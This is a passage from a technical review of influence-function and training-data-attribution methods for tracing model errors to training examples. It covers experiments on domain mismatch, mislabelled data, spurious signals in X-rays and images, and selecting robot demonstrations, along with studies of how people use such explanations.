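For simplicity, this experiment drew its opponents from the test images rather than the training images, on the grounds that ImageNet's training and test images come from the same distribution. That may be acceptable for an illustration, but searching the test images could not have revealed a domain mismatch.

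The slices also seem to cover only a small part of the model's errors, about 4% if the test set has 50,000 images. An appendix gives that number (50 images for each of 1,000 categories), while the main text gives 5,000. The larger number is more likely, since 5,000 images would include only about five sidewinders, too few to dominate a slice of at least 25.

Coverage was much higher on AG News, a set of news articles in four categories. A language model misclassified 475 of 7,600 test articles, and nine slices contained 438 of these errors. One slice contained 45 business articles, all classified as world news. Examples near its centre mentioned Britain, Nigeria and the Ivory Coast, so the model may have associated country names with world news. Another slice had 139 articles, nearly all labelled science and technology but classified as business. They covered companies such as Google and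 Intel, and the authors suspect that some of the labels are wrong.

Four categories can be confused with one another in only twelve ways, so a table of true and predicted labels would have shown much of this. The slices are more useful when they divide errors of the same type. The paper gives a second, smaller slice of business articles classified as world news, but its examples, which concern a Texas welfare agency, bank signs and a casino in Leeds, have no obvious connection.

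### A planted signal in X-rays

The experiment closest to a domain mismatch used X-rays from a public dataset for estimating the age of children's bones. The model assigned each X-ray to one of five stages of development. Wang, Adebayo and colleagues altered every training image from one stage, mid-puberty, by adding a tag, adding a stripe or blurring the image. They did not alter the test images. This imitates a dataset in which most of the images in one category came from a hospital that puts its own tag on its X-rays.

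A model trained on these images can recognise mid-puberty by the added signal and learn little about the bones. The signal is missing from the test images, so the model should misclassify the mid-puberty ones. The authors trained one network for each signal and ran InfEmbed-Rule on each network's test results to search for slices of at least 25 images with at most 40% accuracy.

For each signal (tag, stripe or blur), InfEmbed-Rule returned two slices, and the one with lower accuracy consisted of mid-puberty images. About 80% of that slice's 50 strongest opponents were mid-puberty training images, and therefore carried the signal.

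Training images with the same true label as a misclassified test image normally help the model classify it correctly, and harmful ones tend to come from the category the model wrongly chose. If a category's own training images instead harm the model's predictions on its test images, an analyst has good reason to suspect that the training and test images differ.

However, the 80% is only the share of opponents that came from the mid-puberty category. Every training image in that category carried the signal and no others did, so the figure can't separate the effect of the signal from that of anything else about the category. The paper reports no comparison with a model trained on unaltered X-rays. A table of accuracy by stage would also have shown that the model was failing on mid-puberty. The opponents add a reason to inspect the mid-puberty training images, but someone still has to notice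 what is odd about them. That is easy with a tag but not with a slight blur, and an earlier study had found that human users had difficulty detecting such signals.

### From a slice to an explanation

Wang, Adebayo and colleagues state two limitations. The errors must occur in the validation data, and the user must work out which feature of the opponents is responsible.

A newer method groups the training data directly, without needing a list of errors. *Gradient Atoms* (Rosser, 2026) breaks down the gradients of a language model's training documents into 500 shared directions, the clearest of which correspond to tasks such as arithmetic or refusing a request. The groups can reveal what a model has learned, but they don't show which training documents would cause errors in a new setting.

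The second limitation appeared in the InfEmbed paper's analysis of a small set of chest X-rays for signs of COVID-19. Two of the three clusters contained mostly false alarms, but a layperson could see little difference between the images. Some of the false alarms involved SARS or legionella, according to records of the patients' other diseases, which suggested a possible common cause. But the two clusters contained only six and seven images, so the pattern could easily be chance.

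Even when people can describe a slice, they may be wrong about the model. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, showed 15 people slices from Domino and PlaneSpot and asked them to describe where an object detector was failing. To check each description, they measured the model's accuracy on more images that fit it. People were right more often with these slices than with a random selection of errors. But descriptions that matched more of the images in a slice were no more likely to be correct, and different people often described the same slice differently.

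A slice shows only where the model failed. A dozen misclassified photographs may all contain snow, even though the model correctly classifies hundreds of other snowy photographs. Johnson and colleagues did not test InfEmbed, but the same caution applies to the AG News slice. To check whether country names are responsible for the errors, one would collect business articles that mention foreign countries and see whether the model misclassifies unusually many of them.

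Finding which part of an opponent matters can also narrow down the explanation. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, do this by scoring the pixels of the training image. Their scores are like those Koh and Liang used to alter training images, but they are based on the similarity between the training and test images' gradients, so they don't require a Hessian. For a training photograph of a person with a dog, the map of these scores highlights the person when the test image shows a person, and the dog when it shows a dog. A map like this for the vine snakes' opponents could show whether the clock hands were really responsible.

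### Changing the training data to test the cause

The InfEmbed experiments only identify opponents. In *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)*, Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues (2024) also remove the harmful examples and retrain. They compute their scores with TRAK, a method related to influence functions. TRAK uses random projections to compress the gradients and averages the results over many networks, typically 100.

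D3M averages the scores over the validation examples in each known group, gives more weight to groups with a higher loss, and removes the training examples whose combined effect is harmful. One test used a model that classified faces as young or old. Young women and old men were overrepresented in its training data, and its accuracy on the worst group was 56.7%. Removing about 10,000 of the 50,000 training images raised this accuracy to 75.6%. Randomly deleting images until the groups were equal in size removed 30,000 and raised the accuracy only to 68.5%.

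A further experiment tested whether a description of the harmful images would be enough. It used extra labels in the dataset to find the five types of image with the worst average scores, such as young people with grey hair, many of whom were mislabelled. Removing every image of these types raised worst-group accuracy to 68.4%, so the description captured much of the problem, though less than the individual scores did.

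A version called Auto-D3M finds the groups itself. Like InfEmbed, it represents each validation example by its list of scores. It then finds the direction in which these lists vary most and splits the examples along it. Worst-group accuracy on the faces reached 76.0% without any group labels. On one of the four datasets, the researchers chose the direction by inspection, so the procedure is not fully automatic.

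Removal can't supply examples of a subgroup that is missing from the training data. Yu and colleagues tested the alternative of adding data. Their slices suggested that a model for recognising blond hair failed on blond men, and that a chest X-ray model had trouble with particular camera angles. They added images like these to the training data and compared the result with adding the same number of random images:

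| Model | Worst-group accuracy before | After random additions | After targeted additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blond hair | 37.8% | 42.4% | 59.8% |
| Chest X-rays | 40.3% | 50.0% | 70.1% |

The further gain from adding targeted data is good evidence that the slices reflected a real gap in the training data. Yu and colleagues found these slices without influence scores, so a developer who can describe the failing group may be able to fix the model without tracing its errors to individual training examples.

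## How can a mismatch be told apart from wrong labels or a spurious signal?

An influence ranking shows which training examples pushed a model towards an error, but not why. A harmful example may be mislabelled or ambiguous. It may carry a spurious signal, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection to that label. It may also be an accurate record from a sample that doesn't represent the cases the model now handles, which is a domain mismatch. To tell these causes apart, an analyst usually has to check the original records and then change the data in a way that would help under only one of these explanations.

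### One ranking, several causes

The influence formula uses each recorded outcome, whether or not it is true. If a clerk wrongly records one patient as readmitted, and a patient with the same features really was readmitted, both get the same influence score.

Some training examples rank as harmful even when nobody has tampered with the data. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* describes a network trained on the original MNIST digits that misclassified a 4 as a 2. Six of the ten most influential training images were harmful, and all six were 2s that looked like the misclassified 4. Training examples can also be ambiguous, like an image in Koh and Liang's set of dog and fish photographs that contained both animals. The model's confidence was lower on this image than on any other training image (77%, against 90% for the next lowest), which made it highly influential.

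For each main cause, the table lists what an analyst would expect to find at the top of the ranking and which change would support that explanation.

| Cause | What the most harmful examples look like | Change that would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | They resemble the misclassified cases, and the original records contradict their labels | Correct the labels |
| Ambiguous cases | They resemble the misclassified cases, and experts disagree about their labels | Add a feature or a measurement that separates the categories; relabelling should help little |
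| Spurious signal | They share a feature, such as a tag, that has no real connection with the label | Remove the feature, or spread it evenly across the categories, and keep the labels |
| Scarce or lopsided subgroup | They belong to one small group, and their labels are correct, but the group's outcomes are unusual | Collect more of the group, or give its typical members more weight |
| Changed relation between record and outcome | Their labels were correct where they originated, but similar cases in the target population turn out differently | Replace them with cases from the target population |

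The last two rows describe domain mismatches, but the other causes can overlap with them. A spurious signal causes most of its errors where its link with the label breaks down, so the training data must differ from the target data in that respect. Wrong labels can also overlap with a mismatch, since they may all come from one hospital. The causes are worth separating mainly because they need different repairs.

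### Why fixing the traced error proves little

Several changes to the data can correct the same error. In the simplified readmission model described earlier, three of the four children in the training data came back to hospital, and the model misclassifies a child who stayed well. Suppose that 12.5% of new children come back, as in the full data. The next table shows how each change would affect the loss on the misclassified child and the average loss over new children.

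| Change to the training data | Predicted risk | Loss on the misclassified child | Average loss over new children |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 1.39 | 1.25 |
| Remove one readmitted child | 67% | 1.10 | 1.01 |
| Remove two readmitted children | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Remove or relabel all three | 0% | 0 | infinite |
| Count the healthy child 21 times | 12.5% | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| Collect the 20 missing healthy children | 12.5% | 0.13 | 0.38 |

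Removing or relabelling all three readmitted children gives the best result on the traced error, but the model would then assign zero probability to readmission for any child, and its loss on the next readmitted child would be infinite. An analyst who looked only at the traced error would miss this and might conclude that the three labels were wrong. The new cases used to test a repair therefore need to include both children who were readmitted and children who were not.

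Reweighting works as well as new data here only because the model uses no information about these patients except that they are children. In a model with 127 features, counting one child 21 times would also give 21 times the weight to that child's diagnosis, length of stay and every other feature. Reweighting is an easy way to test whether a subgroup's outcomes are unbalanced, but it can't supply the variety that new patients would.

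### Finding wrong labels

Wrong labels are a good first thing to check because someone can often do so without retraining anything. Koh and Liang flipped the labels of a random 10% of 4,147 spam and non-spam training emails, then fitted a logistic regression to the words in the emails. They simulated a reviewer who works down a ranked list of the emails and corrects every wrong label. The reviewer repaired the data after fewer checks when the emails were ranked by self-influence than by training loss, and both rankings beat a random order. This held on average over 40 repetitions with different flipped emails.

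Self-influence and training loss are closely related, because both depend on how badly the model fits the email. But self-influence is also larger for emails with unusual words. These emails can pull the model towards their own labels, which partly hides their errors. Any advantage of ranking by self-influence over ranking by loss must come from this difference.

Influence methods don't always find wrong labels better than simpler methods do. Sharchilev and colleagues flipped 3,500 or 4,000 labels in each of three datasets and ranked the training examples by their average influence on the test examples. They compared this with a simple detector that ranks each example by the probability the model gives to the opposite label. The influence methods came close to the detector but did not beat it. The extra computation may therefore be of little benefit for finding random labelling mistakes.

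*Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* shows that influence scores can pick out wrong labels in a neural network's training data. The researchers kept only the 4s and 9s from MNIST, relabelled a fifth of the 9s as 4s, and averaged each training image's influence over all the misclassified test images. At one cut-off, the scores flagged almost 90% of the flipped images and only 0.4% of the others. With about 1,190 flipped images and 10,600 correct ones, roughly 96% of the flagged images had wrong labels. For one misclassified 9, the ten most harmful training images were all flipped 9s. However, the researchers could check each cut-off against the labels they had flipped, while someone with an unexplained error would have to choose a cut-off without knowing which labels were wrong.

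The same approach was much weaker on chest X-rays. The researchers relabelled 20% of the positive images as negative, then trained a larger network to detect pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. For one misclassified X-ray, only three of the ten most harmful training images had flipped labels. At the 20% chance rate the researchers used, ten random images would include three or more flipped ones about a third of the time, although they considered the result better than chance. The true chance rate was lower because they relabelled only positive images, so the result is somewhat better than this suggests. Across all the errors, flipped images also had higher scores on average, but their scores overlapped considerably with those of correctly labelled images.

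Some of the other harmful X-rays contained odd patterns or artefacts. An analyst who assumed that a high score meant a wrong label would have wasted time on them or relabelled them incorrectly. The researchers suggest that the scores were worse here partly because they calculated the Hessian only for the network's last layer.

### What a search for odd records misses

If self-influence finds wrong labels, it might seem a good way to find a mismatch too. Myrtakis, Tsamardinos and Christophides (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Influence Signals for Data Debugging*, tested this by planting several kinds of fault in three image datasets and three tabular ones. They calculated influence with TracIn, which follows the training run and adds up how closely two examples' gradients agree at each step. They then compared four ways to rank the training examples:

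- self-influence
- total influence on a clean validation set
- average influence on the validation set, ignoring its sign
- the lowest total influence on any one category in the validation set

Self-influence was best at finding random wrong labels, especially when more than 10% of the labels were wrong. It did much worse when the mistakes were confined to one category. Total influence did worst overall, because a training example's good and bad effects on different validation examples cancelled out.

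None of the four reliably found the faults that most resemble a domain mismatch. One such fault was a category the researchers had made rare. The networks misclassified almost all of its training examples, yet the rankings found them only in a dataset with two categories. In the two datasets with more categories, the detection score (F1, which combines the share of faults found with the share of flagged examples that are faults) was close to zero. Self-influence measured after the first pass through the data found all the rare examples in one of those datasets and reached an F1 of about 0.6 in the other. Adding up influence over all of training had hidden this early signal.

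The other fault was a cluster of images from a different dataset, such as pictures of clothing among handwritten digits, all with the same arbitrary label. The network learned to classify these images perfectly, so their loss was low, which helps explain why self-influence did not flag them. A hospital's training set could likewise contain a batch of records from somewhere very different, and self-influence might flag none of them if the model fitted them well.

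These results show that a clean report from a label-checking tool is poor evidence that the training data suit their purpose. They leave open whether tracing errors can find a mismatch, because none of the four rankings used errors from a target population.

### Mistakes that follow a rule

Systematic mistakes are harder to find than random ones because the wrong records are consistent with each other. *Training Set Debugging Using Trusted Items* (Zhang, Zhu and Wright, 2018) addresses this problem with DUTI, a method that uses a small set of cases whose labels experts have verified. DUTI searches for the smallest set of changes to the training labels that would make a retrained model classify the verified cases correctly. An expert then checks the changed examples. An influence function gives roughly the first step of this search, because it estimates how a small change in each training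 label would affect the loss on the verified cases.

Influence scores can miss much of a fault that covers a wide region. In one test, the training data were 100 noisy points along a wave with two peaks. The researchers turned the second peak upside down, which gave 24 points the wrong values, and placed three verified points near one side of that peak. Influence scores flagged only the training points close to the verified ones and missed half of the wrong values, while DUTI flagged wrong values across the whole peak. An analyst who traces errors from only one part of an affected group may therefore underestimate how far the fault extends.

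Another of their experiments shows that it can be unclear whether a label is wrong. Earlier work had suggested that a German dataset of loan applications was biased against applicants aged 25 or under. To simulate the correct decisions, Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier on 620 older applicants and treated its output as the truth for 340 others, half of them young. The classifier disagreed with 96 of the recorded labels, and the researchers counted all 96 as mistakes. DUTI found these better than influence functions did. But some of the disagreements may reflect the classifier's errors, or a real difference between younger and older borrowers. If the difference is real, the data need no correction, and a model trained only on older applicants would have a domain mismatch when applied to younger ones.

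Zhang and colleagues also explain that a search for wrong labels can flag correct ones when the real problem is a mismatch. In their illustration of covariate shift, the verified cases lie in a region with little training data. The model extrapolates badly and gets them wrong, so DUTI suggests changing the labels of some training examples, even though those labels are all correct. The same thing happens when the model is too simple to fit the true pattern, or so flexible that it fits random noise.

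The researchers therefore conclude that if an expert checks the flagged examples and finds no wrong labels, the cause is probably one of these other problems. The expert doesn't need to check many examples. If one in ten flagged labels were wrong, a random sample of 30 would include at least one wrong label about 96% of the time. Finding none would make widespread labelling errors unlikely, but it wouldn't show whether the fault lay in the data or the model.

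The check also requires a reliable source for the right answer. A hospital can look up whether a patient came back, but for an X-ray, the original report may contain the same mistake as the label, and a second radiologist may disagree with the first.

### Finding a spurious signal

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, planted a spurious signal in photographs of birds and dogs by putting the birds against a sky and the dogs in a bamboo forest. They then trained a network to tell the two animals apart. To check that it had learned the backgrounds, they tested it on pictures of sky and bamboo without any animals. It classified 97% of them as the animal paired with that background in training.

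In an appendix, the researchers calculated influence scores for 50 test images with planted backgrounds. On average, 91% of the top-scoring 1% of training images (86 per test image) carried the spurious signal. The appendix doesn't give the share of all training images that carried it, which matters because the main experiment gave every training image a planted background. The scores were very good at picking out images with the signal if that share was half, but no better than chance if it was about 90%. The appendix also lists domain shift among its tests of influence functions, but its text reports no result for that test.

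The labels of the harmful examples can help distinguish a spurious signal from labelling mistakes. The flipped 9s in the MNIST experiment were labelled 4, the category the network wrongly chose. In the bone-age experiment described earlier, most of the harmful X-rays had the same label as the test images they harmed, a pattern that wrong labels wouldn't normally produce.

Feature attribution can help by showing which part of an image matters. Adebayo and colleagues tested a range of these methods and found that their heat maps highlighted the planted backgrounds. The methods were little use for finding wrong labels, because the heat map for a mislabelled training image looked much the same as the one from a network trained with the correct label. An analyst could therefore use influence scores to find influential training images, then use heat maps to look for a signal they share.

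People may still not act on a problem they notice. Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 participants to rate whether a dog-breed classifier was ready for sale, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). With three kinds of heat map, the median ratings were 4, 4 and 3 for a normal model and 2, 2 and 3, respectively, for one that relied on backgrounds. Most participants noticed that the second model's heat maps highlighted the wrong part of the image, but some recommended it anyway.

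Testing directly for a suspected signal is often easier than retraining. If adding a hospital's tag to an X-ray changes the model's diagnosis, the model is using the tag. Retraining with the tag removed from the training images, or added equally often to every category, would then show whether the tag caused the errors. Deleting the tagged images is less informative because it also removes whatever else those patients had in common.

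### Removing harmful examples from tree models

An analyst who can't identify the cause could still remove the most harmful examples and see whether the model improves. Sharchilev and colleagues tried this on the data with flipped labels. They chose 50 test examples whose loss had risen most after the flips. For each one, they removed the most harmful training examples in batches of 50, retrained after every batch, and measured the loss on that test example and on the whole test set.

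The paper's influence methods reduced the loss on the chosen example much more than the alternatives did. But the fastest versions, which ignore most of the knock-on effects between training examples, made predictions worse on the rest of the test set in two of the three datasets, which the paper describes as overfitting to the chosen example. Versions that traced more of these effects improved the prediction on the chosen example without making the others worse.

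All the versions did about equally well on the chosen example, so that example could not have shown which repairs were harmful. The experiment also had wrong labels to remove. If the harmful examples had been correct records from a scarce subgroup, removing them could have done more damage, as in the case of the four children.

### Tracing a robot's failures to its demonstrations

Some of the clearest evidence on repairs comes from robotics. Researchers often train a robot to imitate recordings of people operating it to perform a task. The trained program, called a policy, chooses movements based on what the robot's cameras and sensors detect. When the robot later fails, nobody has a list of the correct movements to compare with its own, so there is no ordinary loss to trace to the training data.

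Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, solve this by using the outcome of the whole attempt. Let *R* be 1 for a successful trial and −1 for a failed one. Apart from a scaling factor, a demonstration's score is the average over the trials of

*R* × (the demonstration's total influence on the log-probabilities of the robot's actions).

CUPID gives a demonstration a high score if it makes the robot's actions in successful trials more likely, and a low score if it does this for failed trials. It then either removes the lowest-scoring demonstrations from the training data or adds the highest-scoring ones from a new batch.

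In one experiment, a robot arm had to tuck a recycling bin under a shelf-like receptacle. Two thirds of the demonstrations slid the bin into place, and the rest picked it up and put it down first. The researchers then redistributed the weight inside the bin, which made sliding unreliable but did not change how the bin looked. The original policy always slid the bin and failed in every trial. After CUPID chose the demonstrations, the success rate was between 84% and 88%.

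CUPID repaired a domain mismatch in which all the training records were correct. Every demonstration had succeeded when it was recorded, so a search for mistakes would have found nothing. A rival method that favours consistent, predictable demonstrations kept too many of the sliding ones, and its policy still slid the bin. CUPID's repair worked because a third of the demonstrations already showed a better strategy. If they had all shown sliding, no selection from them would have taught the robot to lift the bin.

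A second experiment planted a spurious signal. The robot had to pull a book from a shelf, horizontally if nothing lay on top of it and vertically if another book did. In the demonstrations, a white background usually went with horizontal pulling. The original policy often pulled horizontally when the background was white, which made the upper book fall. It succeeded in 44% of 25 trials. After CUPID removed half of the demonstrations, mostly those that combined horizontal pulling with a white background, its success rate rose to 84%. A method that compared the scenes in failed and successful trials seemed to attribute the failures to the stacked book instead, because the book was present in them.

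Removing demonstrations doesn't always improve a policy. On a simulated task called Square, removing almost any demonstrations made the policy worse, while on an easier task about 15% of them were enough for the best performance. Agia and colleagues conclude that the benefit depends on both the task and the data. A ranking always places some demonstrations last, even if none are harmful.

The planted faults in the bin and book experiments were also large. *ATHENA* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar method to 720 good-quality demonstrations of six tasks, with no planted fault. It trained one large policy on all six tasks and tested it 25 times on each. The policy succeeded in 60.0% of trials when trained on all the demonstrations, 68.0% after a third were removed using influence scores, and 50.0% after the same number were removed at random. With 150 trials for each policy,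 the 8-point gain over the full data could easily be chance, but the 18-point lead over random removal is much harder to explain by chance. The scores therefore identified demonstrations that the policy could do without, but there is weaker evidence that those demonstrations were harmful.

### Choosing simulated data for a real robot

The difference between simulation and reality is a naturally occurring domain mismatch. Simulated demonstrations are easy to produce, but their friction, lighting and robot movements never quite match the real world. In *TUCO*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 1,200 simulated demonstrations for each of three tasks but only ten successful real ones. They used influence scores to choose the 600 simulated demonstrations that best supported the robot's actions in those ten real successes.

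Their method also tries to avoid choosing many demonstrations that do the same job. CUPID gives each demonstration one total score, so its top choices may all support the same few real trials. TUCO keeps a separate score for each trial. It favours demonstrations with high totals, but also those whose pattern of effects differs from the patterns of the ones it has already chosen. The researchers tested each resulting policy 40 times on each task. These are the success rates:

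| Training data | Peg | StackCube | CupCake | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten real demonstrations | 15.0% | 35.0% | 0.0% | 16.7% |
| Plus all 1,200 simulated ones | 17.5% | 40.0% | 20.0% | 25.8% |
| Plus 600 at random | 7.5% | 57.5% | 12.5% | 25.8% |
| Plus 600 chosen by CUPID | 75.0% | 65.0% | 80.0% | 73.3% |
| Plus 600 chosen by TUCO | 82.5% | 75.0% | 100.0% | 85.8% |

Random selection did no better on average than using all the simulated data, so the improvement came from which demonstrations the scores selected, not from having fewer of them. TUCO's lead over random selection was statistically significant for Peg and CupCake but not for StackCube.

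The gains were much smaller when the target was a second simulator instead of a real robot. Training on TUCO's best selections beat training on the full data by 8.4, 10.2 and 5.8 percentage points on the same three tasks, averaged over three training runs. These smaller gains are a reason not to expect improvements of 60 points elsewhere.

The researchers also knew from the start that the simulated and real data differed, and the scores did not show what made the rejected demonstrations unsuitable. A developer can use the selected demonstrations without knowing the cause, but someone who wants to record better ones needs to know what to change. Agia and colleagues suggest that future researchers study what influential demonstrations have in common and turn the findings into instructions for the people who record them.

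## Can the method reveal a mismatch that nobody suspected?

In most of the experiments described so far, the researchers planted the fault and knew what to look for in the ranking. A developer with an unexplained failure doesn't have that advantage. People seem to discover an unsuspected cause only occasionally by reading influential examples, but they do better when software also marks which part of each example matters.

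### Models with a hidden shortcut

*Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical engineer who receives a finished model for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays. The engineer doesn't know that the model relies on a hospital's tag in the images. To test whether explanations would reveal such a problem, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees and photographs of dogs. In each training set, they altered the images of one category by adding a tag or stripes, or by blurring the background.

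The researchers used a "spurious score" to confirm that a network relied on the signal. They took images that lacked the signal and that the network had assigned to other categories, then added the signal. The score is the share of these images that the network then assigned to the category altered in training. They classed a network as defective if its score was above 0.85, and as sound if its score was below 0.1 for every signal and category. The experiment therefore left out networks that rely only partly on a signal, which may be common in practice.

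The researchers used three measures to judge each kind of explanation:

- For a known signal, they gave the defective network images containing the signal and checked whether the explanation pointed to it.
- For an unknown signal, they gave ordinary images to a defective and a sound network. If the two explanations look alike, they give the engineer no warning.
- For false alarms, they gave images containing the signal to both networks. If the explanations look alike here, a sound network will appear defective.

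### When the rankings changed

With influence functions, the explanation is a ranking of training images. Adebayo and colleagues summarised each ranking by the share of top-ranked images that had the same true category as the test image. They then statistically tested whether the distribution of this share differed between the two networks.

When the test image contained the signal, whether a tag, stripes or a blur, the share was higher in the defective networks. For example, a network that recognises young hands by their tag treats any two tagged X-rays as similar, so the tagged training images have the most influence on a tagged test image. For ordinary test images, the share did not differ significantly between the networks. The researchers therefore advise choosing a test image that contains the suspected signal, which requires someone to suspect it already.

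Even the higher share could mislead an engineer. If the test image shows a young child's hand, finding other young children's hands at the top of the ranking is reassuring, so the defective network looks better than the sound one.

However, the measure may understate how well the method reveals unknown signals, because it counts categories rather than tags. If the tag was on every training image of young hands, a careful reader would have seen it on any of these images that ranked highly for an ordinary X-ray, but the measure would not have changed. The false-alarm result is also puzzling, because the test found no significant difference between sound and defective networks on images with the signal, even though the share was higher in defective networks.

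The researchers calculated the scores on a simpler linear model trained to imitate each network. The outputs of the two models had a correlation of 0.87. This substitution could explain some of the failure to detect unknown signals.

### Two hundred users

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate whether a dog-breed classifier was ready for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model before, and about a quarter had no familiarity with the subject. The researchers warned one group that the model might rely on spurious signals and told the other group nothing. Participants saw influential training images, a heat map, concept scores or no explanation. Concept scores measure how much a category depends on something the user has chosen to test, such as a tag. These are the median ratings:

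| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Defective model, no warning | Defective model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Influential images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Heat map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

With influential images, the median rating was 3 for both sound and defective models, with or without a warning. Among unwarned people, these ratings were one point lower than those given without an explanation, for both kinds of model, and the paper marks both differences as statistically significant. The images seem to have made people more cautious without helping them tell the models apart. Only people who had both a warning and concept scores clearly rejected the defective model.

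A median on a five-point scale is coarse, and equal medians can hide differences in the ratings. The medians are also unreliable, since the group that saw no explanation rated the defective model higher than the sound one after a warning. The task also differed from tracing an error, because participants judged a model as a whole rather than looking for the cause of a particular mistake. The study is good evidence that influential images don't protect an ordinary user from a defective model, but weaker evidence about whether they help an expert investigate a known failure.

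### Does it help to start from errors?

A year later, a method that clusters errors by their influence scores traced a planted signal in similar X-rays back to the altered category. It probably succeeded partly because it started from labelled errors. Most ordinary X-rays belong to categories without the signal, so their influence rankings contain little that looks suspicious. A misclassified X-ray from the affected category can lead back to the altered training images even though it doesn't contain the signal itself.

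An example from Bacha and George supports this explanation. They trained a network to distinguish sheep from cows after adding a red square to the training images of sheep. The network then often mistook sheep without the square for cows. For one of these errors, the most influential training image was a sheep with the square, and a map of that image highlighted the square. An ordinary heat map of the test image highlighted the sheep, since that image had no square. So the test image doesn't always need to contain the signal, as the 2022 advice suggests, at least if the analyst starts from an error. But this is only one example, and the researchers already knew about the square.

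The clustering study also differed from the 2022 study in other ways. It combined the influence scores of at least 25 test images and calculated them on the network itself instead of an imitation of it. It measured success by the share of harmful training images that came from the altered category, so nobody had to look at the images and notice a tag. Neither study changed these conditions one at a time, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from starting with errors.

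In *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021) separated two of these conditions by giving labelled errors to human readers. They trained a model to classify film reviews as positive or negative, after planting words in the training data that revealed the label. For example, they inserted certain neutral adjectives into positive reviews. In the test data, the same adjectives appeared in both kinds of review, so the model made mistakes.

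Nine graduate students who had worked with similar models tried to identify the planted words. For each type of explanation, they saw ten reviews that the model had misclassified. They could also type in their own text and see the model's prediction.

| Explanation | Planted words identified | Predictions requested | Minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influential training reviews | 3.7% | 6.4 | 8.0 |
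| Important words highlighted in the misclassified review | 31.6% | 22.1 | 8.2 |
| Important words highlighted in influential training reviews | 47.0% | 28.6 | 10.1 |

With influential reviews alone, the students almost always failed, and most gave up early. Starting from errors is therefore not enough if the reader must also work out which words in a review matter. Nine participants are too few for precise percentages, but the gap between 3.7% and 47% is large. The task was also easier than finding an unsuspected fault, because the students knew the training data contained misleading words.

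Coincidences also make an unsuspected mismatch harder to find. Even if the readmission patients were ranked at random, about six of their 127 features could appear unusually common or rare among the top patients at the usual 5% threshold. Someone who already suspects age needs to check only that feature instead of all 127.

Grouping similar errors before people look at them can help. In the experiment by Johnson and colleagues, people's descriptions of where an object detector failed were correct 35% of the time when they saw random errors, 49% with groups from PlaneSpot and 73% with groups from Domino. Only Domino's improvement was statistically significant. Three people saw each group, and all three gave the same description for only a quarter of the groups. They also only had to describe where the model failed, which is easier than finding the cause in its training data.

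### Two patterns that nobody had reported

Pezeshkpour and colleagues also looked for unknown faults in existing datasets, and their results are the best evidence that the method can reveal something unexpected. In one dataset of yes-or-no questions about short passages, they read the training examples that most influenced a model's errors and noticed that these often had the same form as the misclassified question, such as "Is X the same as Y?"

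Rewording the questions showed that the model was responding partly to their form rather than their meaning. Changing the form to "Is X and Y the same?" should never change the answer, but it changed 10% of the predictions. Asking whether X is different from Y should always reverse the answer, but only 23% of the predictions changed. However, the form of the questions was not associated with a particular answer in the training data, so it isn't a spurious signal in the usual sense.

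The other dataset contains tweets labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither. The researchers read influential tweets but could not identify a cause. They then used software to pick out the most important words in the influential tweets and count how often each appeared. The most frequent included "@", "!", "you" and "is". Hiding "@" changed the prediction for 10.5% of the tweets that contained it, while hiding a random word changed it for 1.8%. The model was therefore relying on words and symbols that have little to do with hate speech.

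Counting which words appear with which labels also turned up some irrelevant words in the tweets, without using a model. Starting with these counts takes less computation, but they can't show whether a model uses the words, and they can't detect a pattern such as the form of a question.

In both cases the researchers confirmed the pattern by editing test inputs. They consider choosing test cases the main difficulty, because some of the errors must involve the fault.

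### What developers look for

There is little research on how people would use influential examples at work. Nguyen, Kortukov and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Practitioner Perspectives On Training Data Attribution Explanations*, interviewed ten people who build or use machine-learning systems in areas such as health care, recruitment and self-driving cars. None knew about training data attribution. Two of the six developers said that a difference between training and test data was a cause of failures. Another doubted that a single training example would be informative in a large dataset, and a doctor said there was hardly any time to look at explanations.

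*Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI* (Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues, 2024) reports the research group's follow-up survey of 31 developers. The researchers gave them a mock debugging tool and two errors to explain, a misidentified bird and a wrong credit decision. The developers could choose to see up to ten training examples. They chose all ten in 64% of cases, and nobody chose fewer than three.

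The developers' theories shaped what they wanted from the tool. Those who suspected a lack of variety in the training data often wanted to add examples, while others wanted to correct labels or remove data. The tool could show the effect of removing examples, changing their labels, or giving them more weight as a stand-in for adding similar data. The developers chose removal in 38% of cases, changed labels in 23% and extra weight in 39%, with no statistically significant preference. They would probably use a ranking more to check a suspicion than to discover a new one. The survey measured only their preferences, so it doesn't show whether they found the right cause.

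Some developers also wanted the examples to be varied. *DIVINE* (2021) selects examples for both influence and variety, and all ten people in a preliminary study judged its selections more varied than those of influence functions. Variety gives a better overview, but it could make a mismatch harder to see. In the 2017 readmission experiment, the clue was that the top four patients were all children, and a more varied selection might have included only one of them.

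Examples can also make an error look reasonable. *Play MNIST For Me!* (2020) found that people rated a model's wrong classifications as more correct when they saw examples that explained them, and suggests that the examples made the model appear to work consistently from mislabelled data. Someone investigating a domain mismatch could likewise wrongly blame the labels.

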